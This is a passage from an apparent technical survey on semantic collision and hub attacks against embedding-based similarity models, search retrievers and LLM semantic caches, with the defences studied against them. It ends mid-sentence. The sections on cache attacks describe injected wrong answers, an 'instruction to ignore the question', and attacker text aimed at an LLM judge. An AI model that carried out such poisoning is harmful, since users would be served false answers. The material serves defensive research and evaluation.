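These explanations all depend on how strongly a model responds to different changes in a text, and two models may respond very differently to the same change. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes this difference mathematically. In the paper's setting, an attacker rewrites a sentence to fool a classifier, the target model, and uses a second embedding model as a reference to check that the meaning stays the same.

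They represent a small change to the text by a list of numbers $u$, which could describe slight shifts in the weights of soft words. For small changes, the squared distances that the two embeddings move are approximately

$$u^\top A\,u \;\;\text{(target model)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^\top B\,u \;\;\text{(reference model)}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the derivatives of the two models and record how strongly each responds to every direction of change. The attacker wants to move the target's embedding as far as possible for a given movement in the reference. The largest possible ratio is

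$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \ne 0} \frac{u^\top A\,u}{u^\top B\,u}.$$

This is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the two matrices, and the best direction satisfies $Au = \lambda^* Bu$.

For example, suppose there are only two kinds of change and the reference responds equally to both, so $B$ is the identity matrix. The target responds strongly to the first and weakly to the second, so $A$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. Then $\lambda^* = 4$. If the reference embedding may move by at most 0.1, the attacker does best with the first kind of change, which moves the target's embedding by $\sqrt{4} \times 0.1 = 0.2$. If the reference doesn't respond to some change that moves the target's embedding, the ratio has no upper limit.

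This analysis covers ordinary adversarial examples, which keep the meaning the same but change the target's output. A collision requires the reverse, a large change in meaning that barely moves the target's embedding. In the example, the attacker would use the second kind of change, which moves the reference by 0.2 but the target by only 0.1, and the relevant quantity would be the smallest eigenvalue. Even when reversed this way, the analysis would describe only small steps from the target text, whereas a collision may share no words with it.

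The researchers tested their theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, with Sentence-BERT as the reference. They calculated an index for each sentence from its distance to the classifier's decision boundary and its sensitivity to paraphrasing. Given one sentence whose label a paraphrase could flip within a set limit and one whose label none could, the index ranked the first higher about 91% of the time. But they calculated the index from the embeddings of the same paraphrases whose success it was meant to predict, which made the test easier than one on new paraphrases.

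The geometry also suggests why a collision may not transfer between models. A change that barely affects one model's embedding may greatly affect another's, so a collision built from such changes could fail on the other model. No study has yet measured these eigenvalues for pairs of similarity models and compared them with transfer rates.

### What cosine similarity measures

Some researchers trace part of the problem to cosine similarity itself. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that in certain models the cosine between two embeddings can be arbitrary. They study simple recommendation systems, which learn an embedding for each user and each item so that the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts whether the user will like the item.

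Suppose a user has the embedding $(2, 1)$ and two films have $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The dot products are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first number in every film's embedding by 3 and dividing the first number in every user's embedding by 3 changes the user to $(2/3, 1)$ and the films to $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The dot products are still 3 and 1, so every prediction is the same, but the cosine between the films rises to $8/10 = 0.8$.

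If the training objective depends only on the dot products, both versions score equally well on it. Steck and colleagues prove that this happens when a common penalty on large values is applied to the product of the user and item matrices. In an extreme case, one equally valid choice of scale makes every film completely dissimilar to every other. Penalising each matrix separately removes the ambiguity, but it is still unclear whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

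*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training a model on dot products and then comparing its embeddings by cosine. Keeping every item's embedding at length 1 during training prevents rescaling, which would change the lengths. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the embeddings to length 1 *after* training doesn't help, because the arbitrary choice has already affected their directions.

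The proof that fixed lengths remove the ambiguity fails in some special cases. Rescaling the coordinates can move films at $(0.707, 0.707)$ and $(0.707, -0.707)$ to $(0.866, 0.5)$ and $(0.866, -0.5)$. All four vectors have length 1, but the cosine between the films changes from 0 to 0.5. A third film at $(1, 0)$ would rule out this rescaling because its length would change, so the ambiguity should disappear in a large and varied collection.

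The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Steck and colleagues write that cosine similarity itself is not the underlying problem, and one of their remedies is to train with it. The ambiguity probably doesn't affect most of the bi-encoders discussed here. When one network embeds both texts, rescaling its output changes the dot products, which can change the training loss. A model with separate networks for queries and documents could still be affected if it was trained on dot products.

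However, Bouhsine's proof addresses whether training determines the cosine, not whether the cosine measures meaning. It therefore doesn't support Bouhsine's conclusion that the scores of models trained with normalised embeddings reflect genuine semantic relationships. For example, MiniLM uses cosine similarity, yet GASLITE raised the average score MiniLM gave its toxic messages from 0.016 to 0.974.

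Cosine scores can also differ systematically from human judgement on ordinary words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT's word embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words, even after accounting for words with several meanings. They link this to how often each word appeared in the training data. The scores therefore partly reflect word frequency as well as similarity.

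### Why agreement with human ratings isn't enough

Developers usually justify a similarity score by showing that it agrees with human judgements on a test set. This is good evidence about pairs like those in the test set, but little evidence about pairs someone has chosen to make the model fail. The Quora model that Song and colleagues attacked agreed with human labels on 91.6% of ordinary pairs, yet their search found a collision for 97.3% of its targets.

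Both results can be true because a test set measures how often the model errs on typical pairs, while an attacker needs only one error among all possible strings. Suppose only one string in $10^{20}$ collides with a particular target. No practical test of random strings would find a collision, but about $10^{70}$ strings of 20 tokens would still collide. Their rarity offers little protection if an attacker can use the score to guide a search towards them.

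Fleischhacker and colleagues make the same distinction for algorithms that compress data. The usual guarantees cover only inputs chosen without knowledge of the algorithm's random choices, so an algorithm can meet them and still fail when an attacker who knows those choices picks the inputs. Their own hash must meet a stricter condition, that no feasible attack can find inputs that produce a wrong answer. No similarity model has such a guarantee.

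Even among natural sentences, good results on one test may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues' ranking of the 29 models had a correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking on MTEB, a large collection of standard tests for embedding models. The model that ranked highest on MTEB was in the bottom half of their ranking.

The meaning of a high score therefore depends on where the texts came from. Suppose that 1% of the pairs a system compares are true matches, and that the model accepts 90% of the true matches but only 0.1% of the other pairs. About 90% of the accepted pairs are then true matches. Now suppose that an attacker replaces some of the ordinary non-matches, equal to 1% of all pairs, with unrelated texts designed to score high, and that the model accepts 90% of these. The share of accepted pairs that are true matches falls to about 47%, although the model and its accuracy on ordinary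 text haven't changed.

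## Training models to reject collisions

A developer can use a collision attack for adversarial training, which means searching for texts that fool the model, labeling them correctly and adding them to the training data. The correct label for a semantic collision is "unrelated", and ordinary training data contains almost no nonsense text with that label.

### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training nests a second problem inside that one:

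$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{c \,\in\, U(x)} L_\theta(x, y, c)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training data, $y$ is a true match for it, $U(x)$ is the set of all texts unrelated to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The inner step looks for the unrelated text $c$ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer step then changes $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The developer has to repeat both steps because a change that lowers one string's score may raise another's.

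The weak point of this training is that no program can compute $U(x)$. A developer would need a substitute such as Song and colleagues' word filter, which lets some related words through. Those words only make an attack's result less impressive, but in training they teach the model to treat related texts as unrelated.

### Why a collision is a strong training example

Most embedding models learn from a contrastive loss, which compares the score of the true match with the scores of several non-matches $n_1, n_2, \dots$:

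$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S(x,y)/T}}{e^{S(x,y)/T} + \sum_j e^{S(x,n_j)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. With a single non-match $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{(S(x,c)-S(x,y))/T}\right).$$

This loss rises whenever $S(x,c)$ does, so the inner step of adversarial training is the same search an attacker runs. The table shows the loss for $T = 0.05$ and a true match that scores 0.85. The last column shows the non-match's share of the sum in the denominator, which determines how strongly training lowers the non-match's score.

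| Score of the non-match | Loss | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.13 | 88% |
| 0.85 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 0.20 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

A collision with a similarity score of 0.95 gives a loss of about 2.13, while a thousand ordinary unrelated sentences at 0.20 would together give only about 0.002. The usual filters that remove overlooked matches would also discard collisions, so a developer would have to exempt them.

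The table also shows that the contrastive loss is nearly zero once the collision's score has fallen to 0.55, so training barely lowers the score further. That is enough for ranking, because the true match easily outscores the collision, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still accept it. Protecting a threshold requires a loss on the score itself. Paraphrase models of the kind Song and colleagues attacked already use such a loss, because they are trained on yes-or-no labels. For a non-match, the usual loss is $-\log(1-S)$, which is 4.6 for a collision scored at 0.99 and 0.01 for a pair scored at 0.01.

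### The cost of the search

Song and colleagues left adversarial training to future work because it would require a collision search for every training example in every pass through the data. Their search takes 10 to 60 seconds per collision, so one pass over 100,000 training pairs would take 12 to 69 days on a single graphics card.

Even faster attacks take a long time to generate adversarial texts for a full training set. The MS MARCO training set has 532,761 pairs. If the searches ran one after another, building one adversarial text per pair would take about two years with the vector-shifting attack from Li and colleagues, which averages 117 seconds per document, and seven and a half years with token substitution.

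Searching for collisions also takes more computation on larger models. *TROPT* (2026), a comparison of 14 search methods for text, caps each search at $2 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations on the small model MiniLM and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. Both budgets allow roughly 350 rounds of GCG, a common token-substitution method. Ordinary training on a pair of texts with 200 tokens in total takes about $10^{13}$ operations for the larger model, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. One search at the larger model's cap therefore uses as much computation as training it on about 12,000 ordinary pairs.

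A cheaper substitute skips the conversion into words. If $e$ stands for the token vectors of an ordinary non-match, the developer looks for a small shift $\delta$ that raises the score:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} S(x, e + \delta)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this approximately by taking a few gradient steps and shrinking $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows too long. Each step takes about as much compute as one more training pass over the example. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rafiei Asl and colleagues proposed training sentence-embedding models on gradient-shifted embeddings in 2024. This approach is less suited to collisions because the shifted vectors stay close to a real sentence and usually correspond to no text, whereas a collision search can replace every token.

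The developer can also build the collisions once and reuse them throughout training. This avoids most of the extra computation, but the collisions are the worst cases only for the model's original parameters. After some training, the model may score all of them low and still give high scores to others that nobody has looked for.

### The risk to real paraphrases

Training a bi-encoder to separate a target text from a collision can also separate the target from texts with the same meaning. Suppose a target has cosine 0.95 with a collision and 0.85 with a true paraphrase. The angles are about 18° and 32°, so the collision and the paraphrase are at most 50° apart and have a cosine of at least 0.64 with each other. Training that moves the target's embedding away from the collision may well move it away from the paraphrase too. The contrastive loss counteracts this for the paraphrase in the training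 example, but not directly for other paraphrases. A lower attack rate is therefore weak evidence of a better model unless the model is also tested on ordinary text.

### Experiments with adversarial training

The experiment closest to training on true collisions is a short one in Li and colleagues' paper on the vector-shifting attack. They chose 7,000 pairs of queries and matching documents from MS MARCO and used the attack to build one adversarial document from each match. They then trained SimLM, a bi-encoder for search, with these documents as non-matches, alongside the usual non-matches from the same batch.

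The attack's success rate fell on all six test datasets, by an average of 7.9% of its previous value. On one dataset, the attack had originally succeeded for 98.4% of rankings, meaning that the adversarial document outranked at least one relevant document. An average reduction would lower that figure to about 91%. Ordinary search results did not get worse, and the standard measure of their quality, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.002.

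Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They don't report whether they built new adversarial documents for the trained model or reused those built for the old one. Reused documents should be the easiest to resist, so the small reduction is disappointing if they reused them, but modest evidence of real protection if they built new ones. They also don't report how well the trained model resists token substitution.

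The labels were probably also imperfect. Three search experts judged 30 documents from the same attack and found that 93% expressed different information from the original. The remaining 7% would have been wrongly labeled as non-matches in training, and some of the 93% may still have shared a topic with the original.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers more kinds of training and attack. It compares models trained with PGD and with token substitution, each at several strengths, to test whether stronger training makes them more robust. These methods did not reliably help against content injection, in which the attacker adds material such as the query itself instead of swapping tokens, so training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to another. On ordinary data, the trained models often did as well as the original or better.

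That study also reports the average number of steps that a successful attack needed, which suggests that the attacks were run again on each trained model. This is the right test because, as Song and colleagues note in citing the principle, an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. For adversarial training, this means searching again with the new parameters.

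In Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, the adversarial texts are on topic but false. A language model rewrote correct passages by adding invented facts, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. The researchers trained MiniLM on triples of a query, a correct passage $d^+$ and a non-match $d^-$, with the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; S(q, d^-) - S(q, d^+) + 0.2\big).$$

This loss is zero once the correct passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the non-match. In 30% of the triples, the non-match was the false rewrite of the correct passage, and in the rest it was a random passage.

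An attack counted as successful if a false passage outranked the correct one and misled the language model that wrote the answer. When 10% of the data was replaced with false versions, the success rate fell from 10.1% to 7.2% with adversarial training. At 5%, it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Each condition had only 33 to 190 queries, and the figures at 5% match two and three successes out of 33. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

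The share of queries with the correct passage in the top five rose from 25.9% to 31.9% at the 10% level, but Kumar and colleagues caution that the model may have partly memorised which passages were correct. On a medical collection, the trained model was about as vulnerable as the ordinary one. Kumar and colleagues excluded gradient attacks from their tests and warn that a model trained only on these rewrites may fail against such attacks.

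None of these results shows that a model trained on confirmed unrelated texts can resist a new search. To test this, researchers could search for collisions using Song and colleagues' word filter, have people check a sample of them, train the model on the collisions and then run the search again on the trained model. The second search would need at least as much computation as the first, and the experiment would need to include an attack not used in training. This would require no new techniques, and with a small model and a few thousand targets, the search would take days.

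### Training for the opposite failure

Some robustness training addresses the opposite problem from collisions, in which a model gives related texts similarity scores that are too low. Magomere and colleagues studied this problem in systems that match claims on social media with existing fact-checks. People change names, make typing errors or switch dialect when they share a claim, and the system should still find the same fact-check.

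Magomere and colleagues had GPT-4o edit claims and check that the original fact-check still applied. They trained an MPNet model to give similar embeddings to differently worded versions of the same claim, using 70,954 pairs, and describe this as distillation. They also tried ordinary training on claims paired with their fact-checks, and a combination of the two. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when the right fact-checks rank near the top. The last row comes from a separate collection of new claims.

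| Claims | Original model | Distillation | Claim and fact-check pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Negation | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Replaced names | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| New claims | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The training worked, and scores on unedited claims rose too. But distillation alone barely helped with new claims, and none of these tests measures collisions. An objective that only brings embeddings together could encourage collisions, because a model could satisfy it perfectly by giving every text the same embedding, which would make every pair of texts collide.

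The negation row shows the conflict most clearly. "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and the same sentence with "not" need the same fact-check, so a model for this task should ignore the "not". But ignoring negation would make a semantic cache treat the questions about safe and unsafe painkillers as the same.

Results for untrained models suggest that the choice of non-matches matters a lot. A single negation lowered the precision of sentence-t5-large by 27.2 points on one dataset, whereas a DistilRoBERTa model gained 1.8. Magomere and colleagues suggest that Sentence-T5 is so sensitive because it was trained with contradictory sentences as hard negatives. That would also help explain why Sentence-T5 did well on the altered sentences of *Sentence Smith* even though "lucrarea" disrupts it. Hard negatives seem to teach a model about the particular difference they contain, so a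 developer who wants a model to reject nonsense probably has to include nonsense among the hard negatives.

### Spreading the embeddings out

Another approach changes the whole embedding space instead of correcting individual strings. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training models to spread their embeddings more evenly, because the models they tested with crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. They reason that if queries occupy a wider region, an attacker needs more passages to cover them. A simple way to do this is to add a penalty on the squared cosines between the $k$ random texts in a batch:

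$$R = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \big(f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)\big)^2$$

where the embeddings have length 1. Squaring is important. If half the embeddings pointed in one direction and half in the opposite one, the plain average of the cosines would be about 0, even though all the texts shared two directions. The average square would be 1. For perfectly even embeddings with 768 dimensions it would be $1/768$, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.04 in either direction.

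Such training might do little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, since Ben-Tov and Sharif note that crowding doesn't seem to correlate with it. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 already includes a term with a similar purpose. But the training would help only if crowding causes the weakness, which the correlation doesn't show.

The penalty applies only to texts in the training batches, so it doesn't constrain where the model embeds a string of nonsense. It also might make hubs harder to build without stopping collisions with one known target, as GASLITE's success on MiniLM suggests.

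### Proofs of robustness

A certified guarantee would replace testing with a proof that no text in a stated set $C$ can reach the threshold $\tau$:

$$S(x, c) < \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

For collisions, the ideal set would be $U(x)$, but a proof needs an exact definition of its subject and "unrelated" has none.

A more practical set contains every text within a few word changes of a known one. Suppose replacing any one token provably changes the score by at most $b$. An unrelated text that scores 0.20 then stays below a threshold of 0.80 after $k$ replacements as long as $0.20 + kb < 0.80$. If $b = 0.05$, the guarantee holds for up to 11 replacements.

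No useful model can extend this guarantee to every string. If an unrelated text and a true paraphrase of the target both have 30 tokens, replacing the tokens one at a time turns the first into the second. The score has to rise from 0.20 to at least 0.80 over those replacements, so $30b$ must be at least 0.60. This makes $b$ at least 0.02 and limits the guarantee to 29 replacements, so it never covers a search that replaces all 30 tokens.

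## Filters and second checks around a similarity model

A developer can also leave the similarity model as it is and add checks around it. Each check looks for a property that collisions have and ordinary matches lack. It stops a deliberate attack only if the attacker can't remove that property without weakening the attack. Perplexity filters often fail because an attacker can search for collisions that are fluent.

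### Limiting vector length

Dot-product models give higher scores to longer vectors, so Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest one among the real passages. This rule never removes a real passage. It stopped GASLITE's passages on the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, where, without the filter, a single GASLITE passage had reached the top ten for every query on a topic.

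They then changed the attack to produce passages with shorter vectors by subtracting a penalty for vector length from the similarity score. With ten of these passages in the collection, at least one got past the filter and into the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries, compared with about 0% for simpler attacks.

The attack recovered so little because the filter removed most of the advantage it got from long embeddings. If ordinary passages have embeddings of length 1.7 and the filter allows lengths up to 2, a passage at the limit gains a factor of only $2/1.7 \approx 1.18$ from its length, whereas one of length 8.5 would gain a factor of 5. The attacker has to make up the difference with a better direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that more tuning of the attack would improve on 9.6%. The filter doesn't help models that use cosine similarity.

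### Counting the topics that retrieve a text

A defender can detect hubs by counting the unrelated queries that retrieve them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a program from Cisco that looks for such texts in four steps:

1. It assembles 10,000 test queries. Half are the embeddings of random documents, and half are the centres of document clusters.
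2. It retrieves the 20 closest texts for each query and counts how often each text appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. It measures how far each text's count lies above the median, in units of the median absolute deviation. A few extreme hubs hardly affect these two statistics, but they could distort an ordinary average.
4. It groups the queries into $n$ topics and calculates how evenly the text's appearances are spread among them.

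If $p_j$ is the share of a text's appearances that come from topic $j$, its spread is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j.$$

With four topics, a text's spread is 1 if it appears equally often for all four, 0.5 if it appears equally often for only two, and 0 if it appears for only one.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. In both, nine of the ten items with the highest suspicion scores were hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs. The team made the hubs by optimising embeddings directly, so hubs made of real words might stand out less.

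Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to detect this way. Their average spread was 0.06, compared with 0.92 for hubs aimed at all queries. When the collection also contained 15 harmless hubs, none of the ten topic-specific hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious items. Scanning only with queries about the right topic found all ten, but a defender who doesn't know the topic has to scan every topic separately.

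A collision aimed at a single target is even harder for the scan to detect. The scan fills $10{,}000 \times 20 = 200{,}000$ places, so in a collection of 5,000 texts each appears 40 times on average. A collision that matches only one test query appears once, so it stands out less than an ordinary document. If no test query resembles its target, it may not appear at all. Habler and colleagues say the detector's limitations include attacks that produce few appearances and attackers who know how it works.

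Zhang, Suya and colleagues found a similar weakness in a defence for image search that lowers the score of any image close to many queries in a stored bank. The defence reduced the share of captions for which a general hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. But hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of those captions, down from 100%, because the captions differed from the typical queries in the bank. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the bank might need millions of queries. A version over 100 times faster let general hubs reach the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full version.

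### Secret salts and separate caches

Salting is meant to make a collision useless by changing the input to the similarity model. The operator of a semantic cache chooses a secret string, the salt, and adds it to every stored and incoming question before computing the embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the salt has to build the collision without it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested random five-token salts as a defense against their cache attack. Without a salt, the match rate was between 80% and 87%. Adding one lowered the rate by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points on an ordinary semantic cache and by 8.3 to 10.8 points on a cache that reuses the language model's intermediate calculations, depending on where they put the salt. Even with the best placement, more than 60% of the attacks still worked.

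Salts protect passwords well because of the avalanche effect in cryptographic hashes, which embedding models lack by design. Adding the same five tokens to two texts tends to move both embeddings in a similar direction, and may even bring them closer. Suppose two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of 0.80, and the salt adds the same vector of length 0.5 to both, at right angles to each. The new cosine is

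$$\frac{0.80 + 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.84.$$

Real models do more than add vectors, which is presumably why the salt broke some of the collisions. But the attack had already transferred from BGE to E5, and switching models is a much larger change than adding five tokens.

A stricter threshold may provide much of the same benefit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested both defences on key collisions, the texts this cache attack produces, setting each defence to reject about 5% of genuine matches. Salting blocked all the collisions, and the stricter threshold blocked nearly all.

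Giving each user a separate cache is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any property of the colliding text. The cache returns a stored answer only to the user whose question produced it, so an attacker's entry can't reach anyone else. However, users can no longer share answers, and sharing is the main reason for having a large semantic cache. If 50 people each ask the same question once, the language model runs once with a shared cache but 50 times with separate caches, which also store 50 nearly identical entries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this drawback but don't measure it.

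### A second judge for each match

A system can also run a second, more thorough model on the two texts before accepting a match. The second model can be slower because it runs only on pairs that passed the first check.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested several second checks on a semantic cache that used E5, against three kinds of attack. The first is the key collision. The second adds a wrong answer to the victim's question, and the third rewrites the question to include a wrong answer, as in "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" The last two produce texts related to the question, so they aren't semantic collisions, but a cache has to reject them too. The table shows the share of attacks that each check blocked when set to reject about 5% of genuine matches.

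| Check | Key collision | Added answer | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cosine threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Agreement of three embedding models | 98.6% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Entailment model | 87.8% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Large language model | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |

The entailment model was a small cross-encoder that estimated the probability that each question followed from the other and used the lower of the two as its score. Compared with a stricter threshold, it blocked far more of the related texts but fewer of the key collisions. A cross-encoder trained only to recognise paraphrases could work poorly as a second check, since Song and colleagues' gradient search fooled such models on nearly all its targets.

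The large language model was the best of these judges, but it took 4.4 seconds per match, which could cancel much of the time saved by the cache. It performed worse when it was also shown the stored answer. For 30.1% of the genuine matches, all ten of its votes were then to reject, so no cut-off could keep false rejections near 5% and still block attacks.

### LaCache

Liang and colleagues check the answer instead of the question. An attacker writes the question stored in the cache but controls the answer only indirectly, through the language model. Their system, LaCache, works as follows:

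1. When a new question matches a stored one, the language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer.
2. The system compares the embedding of these tokens with that of the first 20 tokens of the stored answer.
3. If their cosine reaches a second threshold, 0.70 in the main test, the system returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the language model finishes the new one.

The table shows how many of the attacks that got the malicious answer from the language model still matched the victim's question. Each attack also used an optimised string to raise the questions' similarity.

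| Attack | Without LaCache | With LaCache |
|---|---|---|
| Key collision | 80% | 0% |
| Added answer | 91% | 4% |
| Instruction to ignore the question | 95% | 1% |
| Misleading background text | 97% | 14% |

The share of genuine paraphrases that got a stored answer fell from 100% to 93%, or from 95% to 85% with MiniLM embeddings. More varied answers also caused false rejections. When the language model chose its words more randomly, at a temperature of 1, only 87.9% of the paraphrases got a stored answer. The check added 108.5 milliseconds per match, or 68.6 with a faster method of generating tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache would keep 73% to 97% of its savings in computing time, depending on how often questions match and how long the answers are.

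LaCache relies on the malicious answer differing clearly from the right one within its first 20 tokens. An answer that changes only a fact may not differ enough. In an example from Liang and colleagues, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine answer, above the threshold of 0.70. Their proof that LaCache detects attacks applies only when the two answers have distant embeddings, so it doesn't cover such cases. In the test by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, LaCache blocked all the key collisions but only 36.8% of the added answers and 39.3% of the rewritten questions.

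An attacker can also ask the language model to give the correct answer first and the malicious statement afterwards, so that the difference appears later. This worked in 15.0% of 200 attempts without an optimised string and in 17.0% with one. In 29 of the 34 successes with an optimised string, the victim would have read the complete correct answer first and then, often, a statement contradicting it.

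### Deleting parts of the stored question

Zhang, Yao and colleagues developed a defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that doesn't run any model when a match occurs. Attack texts usually combine wording that resembles the victim's question with extra material that produces the malicious answer. The defence relies on this, because deleting the extra material should make the stored text more similar to the question.

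Let $k$ be the stored text, $q$ the incoming question and $D(k)$ a set of shortened versions of $k$. The deletion gain is

$$DG(k,q) = \max_{s \in D(k)} \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q)),$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. The question about Samuel Blackwell that includes "1945" has a cosine of 0.974 with "What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell?" Without the year, the cosine is 0.996, a gain of 0.022. The threshold in this test was about 0.003.

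Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also gives a positive gain, so a second test checks whether the deleted text affected the stored answer. It looks for deleted words, such as "1945", that appear in the answer but not in the incoming question. It also checks whether the deletion makes the stored text much less similar to the answer. The cache rejects the match only if the deletion gain is above its threshold and the second test finds an effect.

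The table shows the share of attacks that delivered a malicious answer from the cache.

| Attack | No defence | With both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Key collision | 91.6% | 1.4% |
| Added answer | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Rewritten question | 30.0% | 0.6% |

The cache computes the embeddings of all the shortened versions when it stores an entry, so the check takes 0.02 to 0.12 milliseconds. The extra data takes up 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. On three collections of real prompts, the defence rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid matches. In a separate replay of questions through caching software, the share answered from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%, partly because the defence removed malicious matches.

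This defence might be less effective against a strict semantic collision, which shares no wording with the target question. If the search chose every token for its combined effect with the others, deleting some of them could lower the similarity, making the deletion gain negative. Such a string would be unlikely to make a language model produce a malicious answer of the attacker's choosing, but it could still make the cache return a useless one. Neither this defence nor LaCache applies directly to search engines or duplicate detectors, which have no stored answers to check.

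### Fooling both judges

Adding a second judge helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The probability that a text fools both is

$$\Pr(\text{fools both}) = \Pr(\text{fools first}) \times \Pr(\text{fools second} \mid \text{fools first}).$$

A second judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 80% of an attacker's texts get past the first judge. If the second accepts only 5% of those, 4% get past both. But if both judges rely on shared words, the second might accept half of them, and 40% would get past both. Shared errors probably explain why requiring three embedding models to agree hardly improved on a stricter threshold. Liang and colleagues also found that adding more embedding models to LaCache helped less than their theory predicted because the models' errors were related.

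An attacker who knows about both judges can search for a text that scores high on each, just as Song and colleagues searched for text that was both similar and fluent. If both judges take only the attacker's text as input, adding the second may not prevent this. When a judge is a large language model, the attacker's text is part of its prompt and could include instructions aimed at it.

LaCache makes the joint search harder because the attacker wants the stored answer to look like the correct one but contain something else. When Liang and colleagues designed attacks against both of its checks, none of the 200 key collisions passed, and only 4 of 200 texts with an instruction to ignore the question did. But the search used answers generated in advance and ran the language model only on the finished texts. A search that checked the model's actual answer at each step might succeed more often.

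Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew their defence. One attacker knew the rules and received the deletion gain of each attempt, but the defence still reduced this attacker's success from 26.2% to 2.5%. Another knew the victim's exact question and used gradients to keep the deletion gain low. This attacker succeeded for 8.7% of targets with the defence and 58.7% without it. Spreading the extra material throughout the question made it harder to detect, but the language model then no longer gave the malicious answer, even without a defence.

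### When most alarms are false

A filter with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest texts. Among a million texts:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Honest texts | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged texts, or 0.9%, are attacks. The filter would have to flag no more than about 0.009% of legitimate texts for at least half of the flagged texts to be attacks.

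These error rates are realistic for a good filter. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues set their defence to reject 1% of genuine matches, it blocked 90.5% of key collisions but only 57.9% of the rewritten questions. At the same setting, the large language model blocked none of the rewritten questions, partly because ten votes allow only a few cut-offs.

The damage from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged text. In a semantic cache, each one only means an extra run of the language model, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is easy to accept. False alarms are a much bigger burden if a person has to read every flagged text, and they hurt honest authors if a search engine automatically deletes flagged pages. Habler and colleagues ran their hub detector on a million ordinary MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Reviewing the top 0.1% would have meant reading 1,000 passages, all of them false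 alarms. A fixed cut-off might avoid most of this work, because none of these passages scored above 10, while the planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. But those hubs were in different and much smaller collections, so the scores might not be comparable.

Checking flagged texts with a second filter can also reduce false alarms. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both filters flag 81 of the 100 attacks and about 100 honest texts. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, but 19 attacks get through instead of 10.

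## Measuring whether a similarity score can be trusted

Developers usually judge a similarity model by whether it puts pairs of texts in the same order as people do. People rate how similar each pair is, the model scores the same pairs, and both sets of numbers become rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$, and none of the $n$ pairs tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

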